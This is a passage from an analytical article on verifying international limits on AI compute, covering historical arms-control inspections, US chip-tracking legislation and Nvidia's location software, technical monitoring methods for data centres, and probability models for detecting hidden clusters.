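A vault doesn't prevent the kind of trouble UNSCOM had, because it protects the government that supplies the intelligence, and Iraq needed protection from that government. Mathews therefore wants a channel between inspectors and intelligence agencies that guards against misuse by both the target and the suppliers. One way to do this would be to accept photographs, documents and tips from intelligence services, but never let their staff install or maintain the inspectorate's equipment.

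Carnegie and Carson also warn that states gain influence by choosing what to share. Ritter describes an example from inside UNSCOM. Israeli help made the commission less dependent on Washington, and he says some American officials opposed the arrangement because they were losing control of what the commission knew. Having several suppliers of information makes an inspectorate harder to steer, but it also exposes the inspectorate to hostility from each supplier's enemies. UNSCOM had to hide the Israeli connection because Iraq would have cited it as proof of a plot.

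### Relying on an agreement without trusting the other side

Secret monitoring has arguably done more for arms control than trust has. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the great powers' battleships but provided for no inspections. States relied on spies and newspapers to verify compliance. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty was confident that it would soon hear about a new one "from one source or another". Together with a later treaty signed in London, the agreement held back competition in large warships until the mid-1930s.

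Coe and Vaynman explain SALT I in the same way, attributing its success to better satellites after similar talks on freezing missile numbers had failed in 1964. Governments that expected each other to cheat could still sign both agreements, because each believed it would notice. Neither side had to open its bases or depend on an international body. On this view, demanding full openness would have destroyed agreements that secret monitoring could support.

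The argument is strongest for things that are large, slow to build and hard to mistake for anything else. The same interwar governments couldn't agree on limits for aircraft, because a factory making airliners could switch to bombers and no spy could tell whether its owner planned to.

Iraq shows the risk of relying on secret intelligence about something easier to hide. In 2002, American agencies concluded that Iraq was still pursuing forbidden weapons. Coe and Vaynman note that this conclusion rested almost entirely on presumption. Iraq had been good at concealment before, so the lack of evidence didn't surprise anyone. Mathews finds that the UN inspectors' assessments, by contrast, were remarkably close to the truth. A government that finds no sign of a battleship can be fairly sure that there isn't one, but finding no sign of a small laboratory is much weaker evidence, so the government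 may need people on the ground to avoid a false accusation.

### China's objections to tracking in Nvidia chips

AI chips have already caused a dispute of this kind. In May 2025, members of the US Congress introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require exporters to verify the location of advanced AI chips. On 31 July, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back doors in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. The regulator cited the American calls for tracking and claims by American experts that Nvidia already had mature technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors.

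The regulator published no technical evidence. China also had a commercial reason to steer its companies towards domestic chips, so we can't tell from the summons how worried it was. But a proposal in Congress started the dispute before any law required a tracker. The Reuters report on trackers hidden in server shipments followed within weeks and will have made later denials harder to believe, even though the devices weren't part of the chips.

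The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the bill in spring 2026, along with other export control bills, according to The Next Web. CGTN's *China warns against US export control bills, vows to protect firms' interests* (2026) reported that China's commerce ministry objected to the package in April, but the ministry complained about trade and the overuse of national security, not about back doors. A June amendment published by the House Rules Committee (2026) would require exported chips to carry a mechanism for verifying whether they were illegally diverted.

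Compulsory tracking also worries American companies. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, raises the question of whether it would preserve or erode global trust in American technology. The industry association to which Nvidia belongs called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Yet Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia didn't comment. Nvidia's ability to build a tracker doesn't mean that the H20 contained one, but a foreign buyer would have wanted to hear about that ability from Nvidia.

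Nvidia took a more open approach on 30 November 2026, when it announced that companies outside the United States that rent out AI computing must use its Fleet Intelligence software, which verifies where their chips are (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). The software already covered more than 100,000 chips. A Chinese news report told readers not to think of the software as a built-in GPS locator or a remote off switch (凤凰网, 2026, *英伟达出手！强制海外客户部署GPU定位工具*).

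Announcing the software removes one cause of suspicion, because customers know it is there. The arrangement is still one-sided, because an American company checks foreign data centres to help enforce American law. China has no matching right to locate chips in the United States, so the software resembles UNSCOM's cameras more than the satellites of 1972. A treaty could change that by giving both countries the same rights to check and to examine the tool used for checking.

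## How would each kind of monitoring work on AI chips and data centres?

Inspectors could start counting AI chips and filming the doors of data centres straight away. They can't yet reliably tell what the chips are computing, because most of the tools proposed for this still need years of engineering. Until those tools exist, a compute agreement would have to rely more on people, including resident inspectors and spies.

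### How chips differ from uranium

A training run leaves no traces like those from uranium enrichment, which inspectors can sometimes identify on floors and walls years later. The chips are unchanged, and the operator can copy the finished model to another country and delete the files. Any lasting evidence has to come from records that somebody made while the chips were running.

AI chips also have many lawful uses, and switching them from serving customers to training a model takes much less time than converting an enrichment plant.

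Misuse can be over quickly too. In the earlier example, 10,000 chips needed ninety days for a run of 3 × 10²⁵ operations. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty from MIRI that would ban any run above 10²⁴ operations. The same chips would pass that limit in three days. Inspectors who came at random four times a year would have a 3% chance of arriving during the run, so they would need a permanent presence or records they could check later.

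Chip inspectors have a large advantage because very few factories make advanced chips. A party that tracks every advanced chip from the factory knows roughly how many could be missing, apart from those sold before tracking began. But this advantage won't last forever. Baker and colleagues expect more plentiful chips and more efficient algorithms to make any fixed limit easier to break, and doubt that an agreement could prevent this indefinitely. They think monitoring should focus on the most advanced models, so that governments have time to prepare defences before similar abilities spread.

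### Cameras, meters and taps

Cameras are the simplest form of declared monitoring. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes that inspectors count the chips in each declared data centre and then install cameras, mainly to make sure that no one removes any. The equipment already exists, but cameras can't show what the chips are doing.

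Inspectors can learn a little more from a power meter. Chips draw far more electricity when they are busy, so inspectors can use the readings to check an operator's claim that half of them were idle. The readings are much less useful for telling one kind of work from another. Scher and Thiergart think it would be difficult to identify a training run that a government was trying to disguise, though perhaps feasible if inspectors had temporary access to the code and could record the power use of known jobs for comparison.

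Meters also have a margin of error. If 10,000 chips draw 10 megawatts and the meter is accurate to 1%, about 100 chips could run unnoticed. That error is tolerable if breaking the agreement's limit would take thousands of chips.

A network tap copies the data that chips exchange over their cables. Baker and colleagues describe taps, examined by both sides, that would compare this traffic with the job the operator declared. Engineers could add some versions to existing chips, but the strongest would need new hardware around the chip. Proving from the traffic that a cluster ran only the declared job is still an unsolved problem.

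A related design, FlexHEG, puts a secure processor next to each AI chip, inside an enclosure that can destroy the chip if somebody tampers with it. The processor could save snapshots of the chip's memory or control which other chips it connects to. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart estimated that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips.

Inspectors could also limit the capacity of the cables instead of analysing what passes through them. Scher and Thiergart suggest groups of, say, 128 chips with fast connections to each other and very slow ones to the outside. The slow connections could still carry text, since 100,000 words a second come to less than a megabyte. Training across several groups needs much more capacity. For a model with 500 billion adjustable numbers, one full exchange of updates is about a terabyte, which would take 28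 hours over a link limited to 10 megabytes a second, and ordinary training makes such exchanges constantly. A single group working alone would need about 19 years to match the ninety-day run on 10,000 chips.

This method needs no access to the code and only minor changes to existing technology. But researchers keep finding ways to train with fewer and smaller exchanges, so the parties would have to keep revising the limit.

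### Security features inside the chip

Two features that manufacturers already build into some chips could help with monitoring. Secure boot lets a chip start only with approved system software. An agreement could require that software to log the chip's activity and sign the log. Confidential Computing lets several parties encrypt their data so that only one agreed program, running on specific hardware, can use it. An inspector could then test a model without seeing it, and without the owner seeing the test questions.

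Nvidia, Google and China's Huawei have released or announced versions of Confidential Computing. The UK's AI Security Institute has used the technology to run confidential safety tests in a pilot with the AI company Anthropic and the privacy technology group OpenMined.

Those partners were cooperating. A government that wanted to cheat would have the chips in its own buildings, where its best engineers would have plenty of time to break into them. Baker and colleagues expect existing versions to be hackable. China would also have little reason to trust monitoring software that only the chips' American supplier could approve. It may be possible to transfer the right of approval to the inspectorate.

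Built-in features don't remove the need for visits either. If a chip can show signs of tampering but can't prevent it, somebody has to look for the signs. Baker and colleagues recommend random inspections for this.

### Locating a chip by its reply

GPS is a poor way to locate chips, since its signals don't get through data centre walls and are easy to fake. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a method that times messages. A "landmark" server at a known place sends a message to the chip, which replies with proof of its identity. Nothing travels faster than light, so the delay sets a maximum distance between the chip and the server.

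A reply within 10 milliseconds, for example, means that the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometres from the server. If the server is in Kuala Lumpur, the chip can't be in Shenzhen, which is about 2,500 kilometres away. A smuggler can delay a reply but can't speed one up. A slow reply proves much less, because the chip may have a poor connection. The method doesn't reveal the chip's exact address or the data on it.

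The chip signs the reply with a secret key to prove its identity. A smuggler who extracts the key can put it in an ordinary computer in Malaysia, which will send the replies while the chip is used in China. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel) proposes identifying each chip by characteristics of its hardware instead of a key. In small tests, the method recognised up to 100% of previously seen chips.

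The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* accepts that software checks are easier to fool than tamper-proof hardware, but argues that they would still deter large projects, whose owners would have to fake the location of thousands of chips. This argument is more convincing for smugglers than for a government that can have a national laboratory fake the locations.

*Tracking AI Chips*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compares timed messages with alternatives such as video inspections and inventory software. It recommends using timed messages, with physical inspections to follow up suspicious results. Messages cost less than visits and are easier to extend as the number of chips grows. The paper still finds significant shortcomings in this approach, and says its main benefits would be producing leads and raising smugglers' costs. It also recommends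 that a certified third party run the servers, and that a single body keep track of where each chip should be, even after several changes of owner.

### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's software

In early December 2026, the US Congress was close to making exporters check where their chips were, through the Chip Security Act. The act was one of three chip bills being considered for the annual defence bill (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip-Tracking Mandates Are Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports*, 2026). Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the chip measures on 3 December (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). His was the last approval needed to include them, since the leaders of both houses had already agreed (Faisal, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026). China had objected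 in July, calling the bills a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026).

In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) quotes the version of the bill that a House committee passed in March. Within a year of the bill becoming law, the Commerce Department would have to require a way of checking whether exported chips had been illegally diverted. It could choose timed messages, "periodic on-site audits" or other methods. Companies would have to report signs of tampering and any other case in which the check failed to confirm that a chip was still where it should be.

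Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that "periodic" visits don't have to be random and could give owners time to move the evidence. The experience of inspectors in other fields supports this objection. But the wording doesn't rule out random dates, so the Commerce Department could choose them.

The Chinese regulator that summoned Nvidia in 2025 was worried about remote shutdown as well as tracking. The Center for AI Safety's *The Chip Security Act*, which advocates for the bill, quotes a clause saying that the bill doesn't require a "kill switch or geofencing mechanism". The clause addresses the complaint about shutdown, at least formally, but not the one about tracking. The Center for AI Safety also points out that visits would suit data centres with no internet connection, where timed messages can't work.

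The March version would let the Commerce Department record the location and user of every advanced chip exported, but wouldn't require it to. Such a record would be a large step towards a chip registry. It would leave out chips that stayed in the United States, though, and only one government would hold it.

Nvidia will require non-American cloud companies to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which does a similar job without a new law. The software has been free and generally available since May 2026 and also monitors the health of the chips, according to Converge Digest's *NVIDIA’s New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026). In its November announcement, Nvidia said customers could use the software for Commerce Department audits. The company will also continue to visit customers' sites after delivery.

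A smuggler wouldn't install the software on a stolen chip, so the most useful sign of diversion may be a missing report. Suppose that 100,000 chips should report, that smugglers have diverted 500 of them, and that 2% of the others aren't reporting because of faults or repairs. If inspectors investigated only the chips that weren't reporting, about 20% of those they checked would be diverted, compared with 0.5% if they chose at random from all 100,000.

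### Counting and testing chips on a visit

An inspector can compare the chips in a hall with the registry using existing technology. The dummy servers in the Super Micro case suggest that reading serial numbers isn't enough, so the inspector also has to test whether the chips work.

One way to check that the declared chips are real is to give the whole hall a calculation based on fresh random numbers and time it. If 100 of 1,000 declared chips are dummies, the remaining 900 will take about 11% longer than 1,000 real chips would. All the chips have to run at once, because otherwise the owner could use the same real chip twice. The inspector also has to disconnect the hall from outside networks, or the owner could send the work to another building.

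Such a test would interrupt customers for a few minutes, which operators would dislike. It would show that the hall has the right amount of computing power on the day of the visit, but not how the owner used that power last month.

### One inspection, step by step

Inspectors can check what chips did in the past by re-running small samples of their work. For example, a country may be splitting a forbidden run across ten declared data centres, each with 10,000 chips. An inspection of one site, covering the last ninety days, could work as follows.

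1. While the chips are working, the operator's software divides the work into segments, each equal to 100 chips running for an hour. It saves the program, the data and the state of the job at the beginning and end of each segment. These records are encrypted and stay in the data centre.
2. Every day, the operator sends the inspectorate a hash of each record, a short code that changes if anybody alters the record. The inspectorate can't work out the contents from the hash. Like a nuclear plant's mailbox declaration, it commits the operator before anybody knows what inspectors will check.
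3. Inspectors arrive on a date drawn at random. They count and test the chips, then draw 30 of the quarter's 216,000 segments.
4. The operator releases those 30 records to a small cluster that both sides trust. The cluster confirms that they match the hashes.
5. The cluster re-runs each segment from its saved starting point. It reports whether the result matches the record and how much computing the segment needed.

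The re-runs would take a cluster of 100 chips about 30 hours. If a tenth of the segments had false records to hide the forbidden run, the draw would have a 96% chance of including at least one of them.

A convincing false record is hard to make because it has to end in the state the declared program would really produce. The obvious way to get that state is to run the program, but that occupies the chips the operator wanted for something else.

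The starting state of each declared segment must also match the end state of another declared segment or be a declared fresh start. An operator who reports one long training run as several short ones therefore has to explain where the later runs got their partly trained models.

The operator can more easily lie about how long the work took. If it recorded 45 minutes of work as an hour, the re-run would show that a quarter of the time was missing. Over ninety days, 10,000 chips could do almost 8 × 10²⁴ operations in that quarter of the time. The inspector adds up all the chip-hours that the re-runs and other checks support, subtracts them from the total available, and checks whether the remainder is large enough for a violation. Scher and Thiergart call this compute accounting. The operator may claim that the chips were idle during the missing hours, and power readings help the inspector test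 that claim.

The inspector never sees the model, the code or the data. The trusted cluster releases 30 answers, each "match" or "no match", and the rounded running times. A 500-gigabyte model is about four trillion bits, so hardly any of it could leak through so few answers. Baker and colleagues make the same point about confidential tests, where the owner can check beforehand that very little information will come out. The inspector does learn roughly how busy the data centre was and how its owner divided the time between training and other work, which would interest a rival.

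Several parts of this inspection aren't ready. Running the same AI job twice can give slightly different results, because chips may round numbers in a different order. Inspectors have to allow for small differences, and a cheat may be able to hide violations within that margin. An operator could also design code or data to fool inspectors when they re-run the job, and Baker and colleagues list better tests for this among the open research problems.

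The trusted cluster is harder still, because the operator fears that it will leak the model and the inspector fears that it will give false results. Scher and Thiergart call shared infrastructure of this kind "a tall order". The inspector could supply the machines and leave them in the data centre permanently, so that the machines can't carry anything out, but would then have to make sure nobody altered them between visits.

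A mismatch wouldn't prove cheating, because faulty hardware can also cause one. If it spoils one segment in a thousand, 3% of inspections at honest sites will find at least one mismatch. The inspector could start by re-running the segments on either side of the mismatched one. Baker and colleagues suggest escalating from a request for an explanation to more intrusive checks, a temporary shutdown of the cluster or partial penalties.

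### Spies, satellites and confidential tips

None of this works at a site that inspectors don't know about. Intelligence agencies can look for such sites by recruiting informants, breaking into computers or intercepting messages. These methods need no new hardware, but Baker and colleagues say it is unclear how well they work.

Satellites can show construction, power lines and cooling equipment. A hidden site with 10,000 chips might use 10 megawatts, about as much as a medium-sized factory, so a government could put it in an industrial area and attribute the electricity use to ordinary production. A site ten times larger would be much harder to disguise. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as a supplement to other methods, which are more robust.

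Power records can be used in secret or announced monitoring, depending on how the inspector gets them. A spy might steal them from an electricity company, or a treaty might require every large user to publish them. Published records would be easier to discuss with the accused government, but the government would have time to falsify them.

Employees are another source of information. A whistleblower channel has to be public so that they know it exists, but who uses it and when stays secret.

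A government could respond to a whistleblower channel by telling fewer people about a forbidden run, or only more loyal ones. If 50 people know and each has a 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is about 40%. If the government picks more loyal people, who each have a 0.1% chance of reporting it, that falls to about 5%. Baker and colleagues say that the method depends on the number and loyalty of the accomplices. These estimates assume that people decide independently, which is doubtful in a country where everybody has seen an informant punished.

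Inspectors can also interview staff and look for inconsistencies. These interviews are announced, but if inspectors talk to many people in private, the government can't easily tell who said what. Better lie detectors might help, although governments could also abuse them.

### Where the main proposals disagree

Baker and colleagues propose six layers: security features on the chip, network taps, other sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. Each complete layer could in principle verify compliance by itself, so the others could still work if one failed. Both MIRI proposals use many of the same methods but emphasise physical access more.

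| | Baker and colleagues | Scher and Thiergart | Scher and colleagues' draft treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest activity covered | Thousands of chips for several months | Possibly sites with about 5,000 chips | Any group of more than 16 H100 chips |
| Announced | On-chip features, taps, sensors, interviews, tip channel | Inspections, cameras, location checks, interviews, tip channel | Limits on training, chip reporting, inspectors at monitored sites |
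| May stay secret | National intelligence, who sends tips | Who sends tips | National intelligence, who sends tips |
| Available soonest | Tips, interviews, intelligence | Inspections and cameras | Inspectors with continuing access |

Sixteen H100s, an Nvidia chip first sold in 2022, cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the draft treaty would cover ordinary companies and universities. At the speeds used in the earlier examples, 16 H100s would take about five years to reach the treaty's ban at 10²⁴ operations, but only 18 days to reach 10²², above which it requires approval and monitoring. Baker and colleagues exclude such small groups of chips, partly because monitoring them would be intrusive and partly because small violations are hard to distinguish from measurement errors.

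MIRI prefers tracking chips partly because, as Scher and Thiergart warn, secret data centres may be hard to detect, and better distributed training could let many small ones work together. Tracking works well for new chips, which inspectors can follow from the factory, but it can't find chips that a government hid before tracking began.

The draft treaty gives the job of finding hidden clusters to intelligence agencies and domestic police, who would use supply records, electricity data, informants and challenge inspections. Baker and colleagues treat this search as a separate task that every layer of verification must be able to perform. Tracking chips and searching for hidden clusters support each other, because intelligence agencies can use a good chip count to judge whether enough chips are missing to justify a search.

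Researchers disagree more sharply about whether inspections can replace immature hardware. Scher and Thiergart say that giving inspectors greater access can often make up for it, and the draft treaty accordingly starts with continuing physical access to the chips. On-chip monitoring would come later and allow fewer inspections. Baker and colleagues expect the on-chip and off-chip layers to be open to evasion until engineers have done much more work, and look to tips, interviews and intelligence for some assurance in the meantime. The Oxford report by Harack and colleagues, with its estimate of a few years, falls between these positions.

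Scher and Thiergart are right that a person on site can do most of what a better chip would do when the task is counting chips, guarding doors or limiting cables. Their case is weaker for identifying what work the chips are doing. A technician standing next to a server can't see whether it is training a model, and an inspector who wants to re-run the work still needs the trusted cluster. Continuing access also requires many staff and puts secrets at risk. Teams as large as the one at Votkinsk would mean 1,800 resident inspectors for 60 data centres, and each site would have foreign officials beside its most valuable machines every day.

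## Which combination suits which agreement?

Most compute agreements would need open monitoring at declared sites and secret intelligence to find undeclared ones. The balance between them depends on what the agreement limits and who has signed it. Nobody has measured how well the methods would work against a determined government. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), for example, sorts 28 methods by what they target and ranks them by an informal judgement of costs and benefits. The figures in the model below are therefore illustrative.

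### Two ways to cheat

Suppose a government can either misuse a declared data centre or build an undeclared one. The table shows the chance that each method detects each violation.

| | Continuous monitoring | Random inspection | Covert collection | Together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declared site | 90% | 30% | Not used | 93% |
| Undeclared site | Not possible | 5% | 15% | 19% |

The last column assumes that the methods work independently. A violation at a declared site then escapes only if both methods miss it, so the detection probability is

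*1 − (1 − 0.9) × (1 − 0.3) = 0.93*

For an undeclared site it is

*1 − (1 − 0.05) × (1 − 0.15) ≈ 0.19*

With the gains and losses used earlier, deterring a government from cheating requires a 20% chance of catching it. A government that compares the two routes will choose the hidden site, where the chance of being caught is just below 20%, so cheating is still worthwhile.

Better cameras at declared sites wouldn't change its decision. Raising covert collection's chance of detection from 15% to 16% would, because the total chance of detection at hidden sites would then pass 20%. Inspectors could also shift some visits from declared sites to the search for hidden ones. If this halved their chance of catching misuse at declared sites and doubled their chance of finding a hidden site, total detection would fall only from 93% to 91.5% at declared sites and would rise to 23.5% at hidden ones.

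In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) reviewed eight existing proposals and found that they focus more on monitoring known facilities than on tracking new chips or finding hidden ones. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as violations need less compute. But progress on that search may be harder, so they don't conclude that researchers should concentrate on it.

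In the model, better monitoring of declared sites adds nothing to deterrence, so even slow progress in finding hidden sites is more useful. If the search can't improve at all, the parties can track chips to make hidden sites more expensive. By the earlier formula, an extra cost equal to 10% of the gain lowers the threshold to 18%, so the existing 19% is enough.

The 5% for random inspection is plausible for a medium-sized cluster. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) estimates how many American sites use enough electricity to hide a cluster behind their ordinary demand. Its results imply about 700 sites for a cluster of 2,048 chips. MIRI's draft treaty, by Scher and colleagues, allows 20 challenge inspections a year in each country. If one of those 700 sites hid a cluster, inspectors who picked sites at random and always recognised a cluster would have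 about a 6% chance of finding it within two years.

### When methods fail together, or the prize grows

The assumption that the methods fail independently is optimistic. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) compares combining imperfect methods to stacking slices of Swiss cheese, so that one slice covers the holes in another. This works only if the holes are in different places. The paper lists evasion techniques including building underground, pumping waste heat into a large body of water and putting the data centre inside a power plant. A government that did all three could defeat satellite photographs, heat sensors and electricity records together.

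In the worst case for the model, inspectors find only hidden sites that covert collection would have found anyway, and the total drops from 19% to 15%. This overlap matters little at declared sites, because continuous monitoring alone still catches 90%.

A government may also know that its own site is unusually well hidden. Suppose that half of all hidden sites are impossible to find and the other half are twice as likely to be found as the table shows. The overall detection rate is still about 19%, but a government with a site in the first half faces no risk of detection. More visits won't help much because, as Parshall notes, a cluster well hidden from one inspection is likely to be well hidden from the next.

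The most useful second method is one that works better when a state tries to hide from the first. Baker and colleagues give the example of an underwater data centre. It would be hard to see from above, but building it might require one of the few companies with the right experience, whose employees could reveal the project.

The chance of detection needed for deterrence also rises with the value of a forbidden model. Suppose that value doubles, so the government gains 2 instead of 1. If it keeps the model after getting caught and the penalty stays at 5, its net loss when caught is 3, and deterring it requires a 40% chance of detection. Covert collection would then have to find 37% of hidden sites instead of 15%. Doubling the penalty as well would bring the threshold back to 20%.

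This is also the best argument for continuous monitoring at declared sites. Random inspection at 30% is enough on its own to deter misuse when the threshold is 20%, but not when it is 40%.

A government could split a forbidden job between declared and hidden chips, keeping each part too small to break a rule. Baker and colleagues suggest leaving a margin for this, such as setting the limit for each set of chips at half of what the parties want to prevent.

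### Most alarms would be false

Suppose that 1% of 10,000 sites are cheating, and that a test flags 95% of cheating sites and 5% of honest ones. It flags 95 of the 100 cheating sites and 495 of the 9,900 honest ones, so only 95 of the 590 flags, or about 16%, are correct. If 0.1% of sites are cheating, the share falls to 2%.

Parshall's work on electricity shows how quickly false alarms add up. One method looks for the regular pulse that AI training produces on local power lines. The United States has roughly 200,000 of these lines, so a setting that allows even one false alarm per line per day would give inspectors about six million a month.

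Secret intelligence can make the same test far more useful. If inspectors use it to select a group of sites where 20% are cheating, 83% of the test's flags in that group are correct. Inspectors can therefore use an intelligence report to choose where to test, even if the report is much too weak to prove a violation.

### From a secret lead to a shared finding

If inspectors accused every flagged site, about five in six accusations would be wrong, so they need low-effort steps to clear most of the innocent sites first. The table follows the 590 flagged sites through four steps, assuming that a request for clarification clears 80% of the honest sites and wrongly clears 20% of the cheating ones. An inspection is then assumed to confirm 90% of the real violations and to wrongly find one at 2% of the honest sites.

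| Step | Cheats under suspicion | Honest sites under suspicion | Share that are cheats | Who knows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret lead | 95 | 495 | 16% | The inspector |
| Request for clarification | 76 | 99 | 43% | The inspector and the government concerned |
| Short-notice inspection | 68 | 2 | 97% | The inspector and the government concerned |
| Shared finding | 68 | 2 | 97% | All parties |

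Asking for an explanation before inspecting reduces the number of inspections from 590 to 175. The draft treaty gives a government 36 hours to acknowledge a concern and five days to explain, half the time that the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. Baker and colleagues recommend a permanent commission of experts for such questions, as in earlier arms control treaties. If the explanation isn't convincing, the inspector can check that company or site more often for a while. Because the extra checks are a nuisance, they also give operators a reason to keep good records.

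Most governments that were 43% sure would still hesitate to demand an inspection if doing so amounted to an accusation. In the earlier example, an accuser had to be more than 75% sure. At this stage, each side should have a quota of inspections it can use without giving a reason. The draft treaty instead requires its Executive Council to approve inspections by consensus. The council's first members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of itself.

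After a visit, the inspector can share what the team saw without revealing what led it there. Baker and colleagues suggest a partial penalty if the evidence remains ambiguous, so that a government can't build up a large violation from many small, doubtful ones.

The order should change when evidence can disappear. At the chip speeds the draft treaty assumes, a cluster of 10,000 H100s could exceed the training limit in 1.2 days, well before the five days allowed for an explanation had passed. At a declared site, the records the operator has already submitted would survive. Inspectors could also demand a temporary shutdown, though Baker and colleagues reserve this for extreme cases because of its cost. At a suspected hidden site, a request for clarification mostly warns the owner. Inspectors should visit without requesting clarification first, and watch the exits from the moment they announce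 the visit, as the draft treaty allows.

Each step also lets some cheats go, and the deterrence calculation must include them. In the example, 72% of true leads survive both clarification and inspection. If the same is true of covert leads about hidden sites, the usable share falls from 15% to about 11%, and the total for hidden sites falls from 19% to 15%.

### Acting on a lead without exposing its source

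Scher and colleagues note that intelligence prompted the IAEA to demand a special inspection in North Korea, and that satellite images and documents from governments helped the agency investigate Iran's undeclared enrichment.

A quota partly hides which inspections follow leads. If inspectors use five of their 20 annual visits for leads and choose the other 15 buildings at random, the owner of an innocent building can't tell why they came. A government hiding a cluster can guess more easily. If 700 buildings could hold the cluster, 15 random visits would have only a 2% chance of reaching the right one, so the government will look for an informant if inspectors go straight there.

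Inspectors can protect the informant better by finding other evidence of the site. Once they know where to look, they may find a new power line in commercial satellite images or purchases of cooling equipment in customs records. They can then truthfully cite that evidence when they ask for an explanation. They could also visit ten similar buildings in the same region, but this would use up half the annual quota. Or they could wait until more people have learned about the site, although the owner might move the chips in the meantime.

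The draft treaty includes a promise to protect confidential information, but it also requires its technical body to pass everything it receives, unfiltered, to the United States and China. An American tip about a Chinese site would therefore go to Beijing. The treaty needs an exception for tips about the country that would receive them. The inspectorate's leaders should always know which visits began with a tip and who supplied it, so that no government can use those leaders as UNSCOM's were reportedly used.

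### Could one kind of monitoring do the whole job?

A fully open regime has several advantages. Every party could work out the odds of detection, test the equipment and dispute the findings. Countries without spies would have the same evidence as those with them, and no government could use inspectors as cover for spying. Secret intelligence might also become unnecessary if the parties tracked every new chip from the factory. Koopmanschap and Barten think this is feasible because so few companies make the chips, and that the parties would then need to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement began.

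Chips that already exist weaken the case for openness. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. In the model, the chance of finding a hidden site without covert collection is 5%, which deters a government only if its net loss from getting caught is at least 19 times its gain from going undetected. The case for openness should strengthen with time, since AI chips typically last only a few years. Even then, Baker and colleagues suggest publishing some details of the checks for outside scrutiny and keeping others confidential, so that cheats have to worry about methods they don't know.

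The opposite approach would rely almost entirely on intelligence. It needs no consent, can start before the parties sign anything and keeps foreign inspectors away from valuable models. A host can't switch it off the way Iran switched off the cameras. AI development has also involved many people who might talk. Baker and colleagues counted 529 named contributors to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini.

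If covert collection has a 15% chance of catching a violation wherever it happens, a government doesn't need a hidden site to cheat. It can use its own declared data centres, because the risk of being caught is too low to deter it. Baker and colleagues also warn that fewer people may be in a position to reveal a violation as AI takes over more of the research. Countries without their own intelligence services would have to take another government's word that everyone was complying.

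### Three rules for two rivals or for many countries

The table applies this reasoning to the three example rules. "Public" means known to every party from the start, and "delayed" means disclosed shortly before or after a check.

| | Public | Delayed | May stay secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry, two rivals | The register, counting rules and inspection rate | Place and date of each count | Intelligence on smuggling |
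| Chip registry, many countries | National totals, counting rules and inspection rate | Place and date of each count; discrepancies, until the owner has replied | Owners and addresses, except from inspectors; who sent a tip |
| Training cap, two rivals | The limit, alarm rule and instrument designs | Dates of visits; which work inspectors will re-run | Models, code and data; national intelligence |
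| Training cap, many countries | The limit, alarm rule, instrument designs and yearly results | Dates of visits; findings about a company, until it has checked them for trade secrets | Models, code and data; who sent a tip |
| Ban on undeclared clusters, two rivals | The size limit and the quota of visits | The building, until hours before the visit | Informants and satellite capabilities |
| Ban on undeclared clusters, many countries | The size limit, quota and criteria for choosing buildings | The building; the evidence, until after the visit | Who supplied a lead, except from the inspectorate's leaders |

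Open monitoring works best for a chip registry. Baker and colleagues point out that a limit on owning chips doesn't require anyone to check what the chips compute, and the same is true of a registry. Random counts and cameras on the doors would be enough at declared sites.

A chip registry is weakest at the first declaration. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count by the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. They think further work could trace many of the rest, leaving roughly a million chips unaccounted for. In an agreement between two rivals, both should concentrate their intelligence work on those missing chips when the registry starts. In a treaty with many members, manufacturers' sales records could give small countries some of the information that large ones get from spies.

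A cap on training runs needs the most monitoring, because the parties have to check both what declared chips are doing and whether anyone has hidden others. The 90% figure in the model also depends on technology that engineers haven't finished. If continuous monitoring caught only 20% of misuse, it and random inspections together would still catch 44%. That is well above a 20% threshold, but only slightly above the 40% threshold that a more valuable AI model might require.

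Two rivals could inspect each other directly, as the United States and the Soviet Union did. If they feared the other side's officials would steal secrets, Baker and colleagues suggest that a national verification office could hire citizens of third countries to conduct interviews. A treaty with many members would probably need an international inspectorate, which they would find easier to trust but which would take longer to set up.

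A ban on undeclared clusters relies most on intelligence, because the violation is the hidden site itself. The parties should therefore consider what intelligence can detect when they set the size limit. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that satellites can find most unhidden clusters of 10,000 H100s or more, and that detection becomes much harder below that size. Even clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s can go undetected if they are actively concealed. Two rivals that set the limit much lower than 10,000 would depend mainly on informants and luck to find violations.

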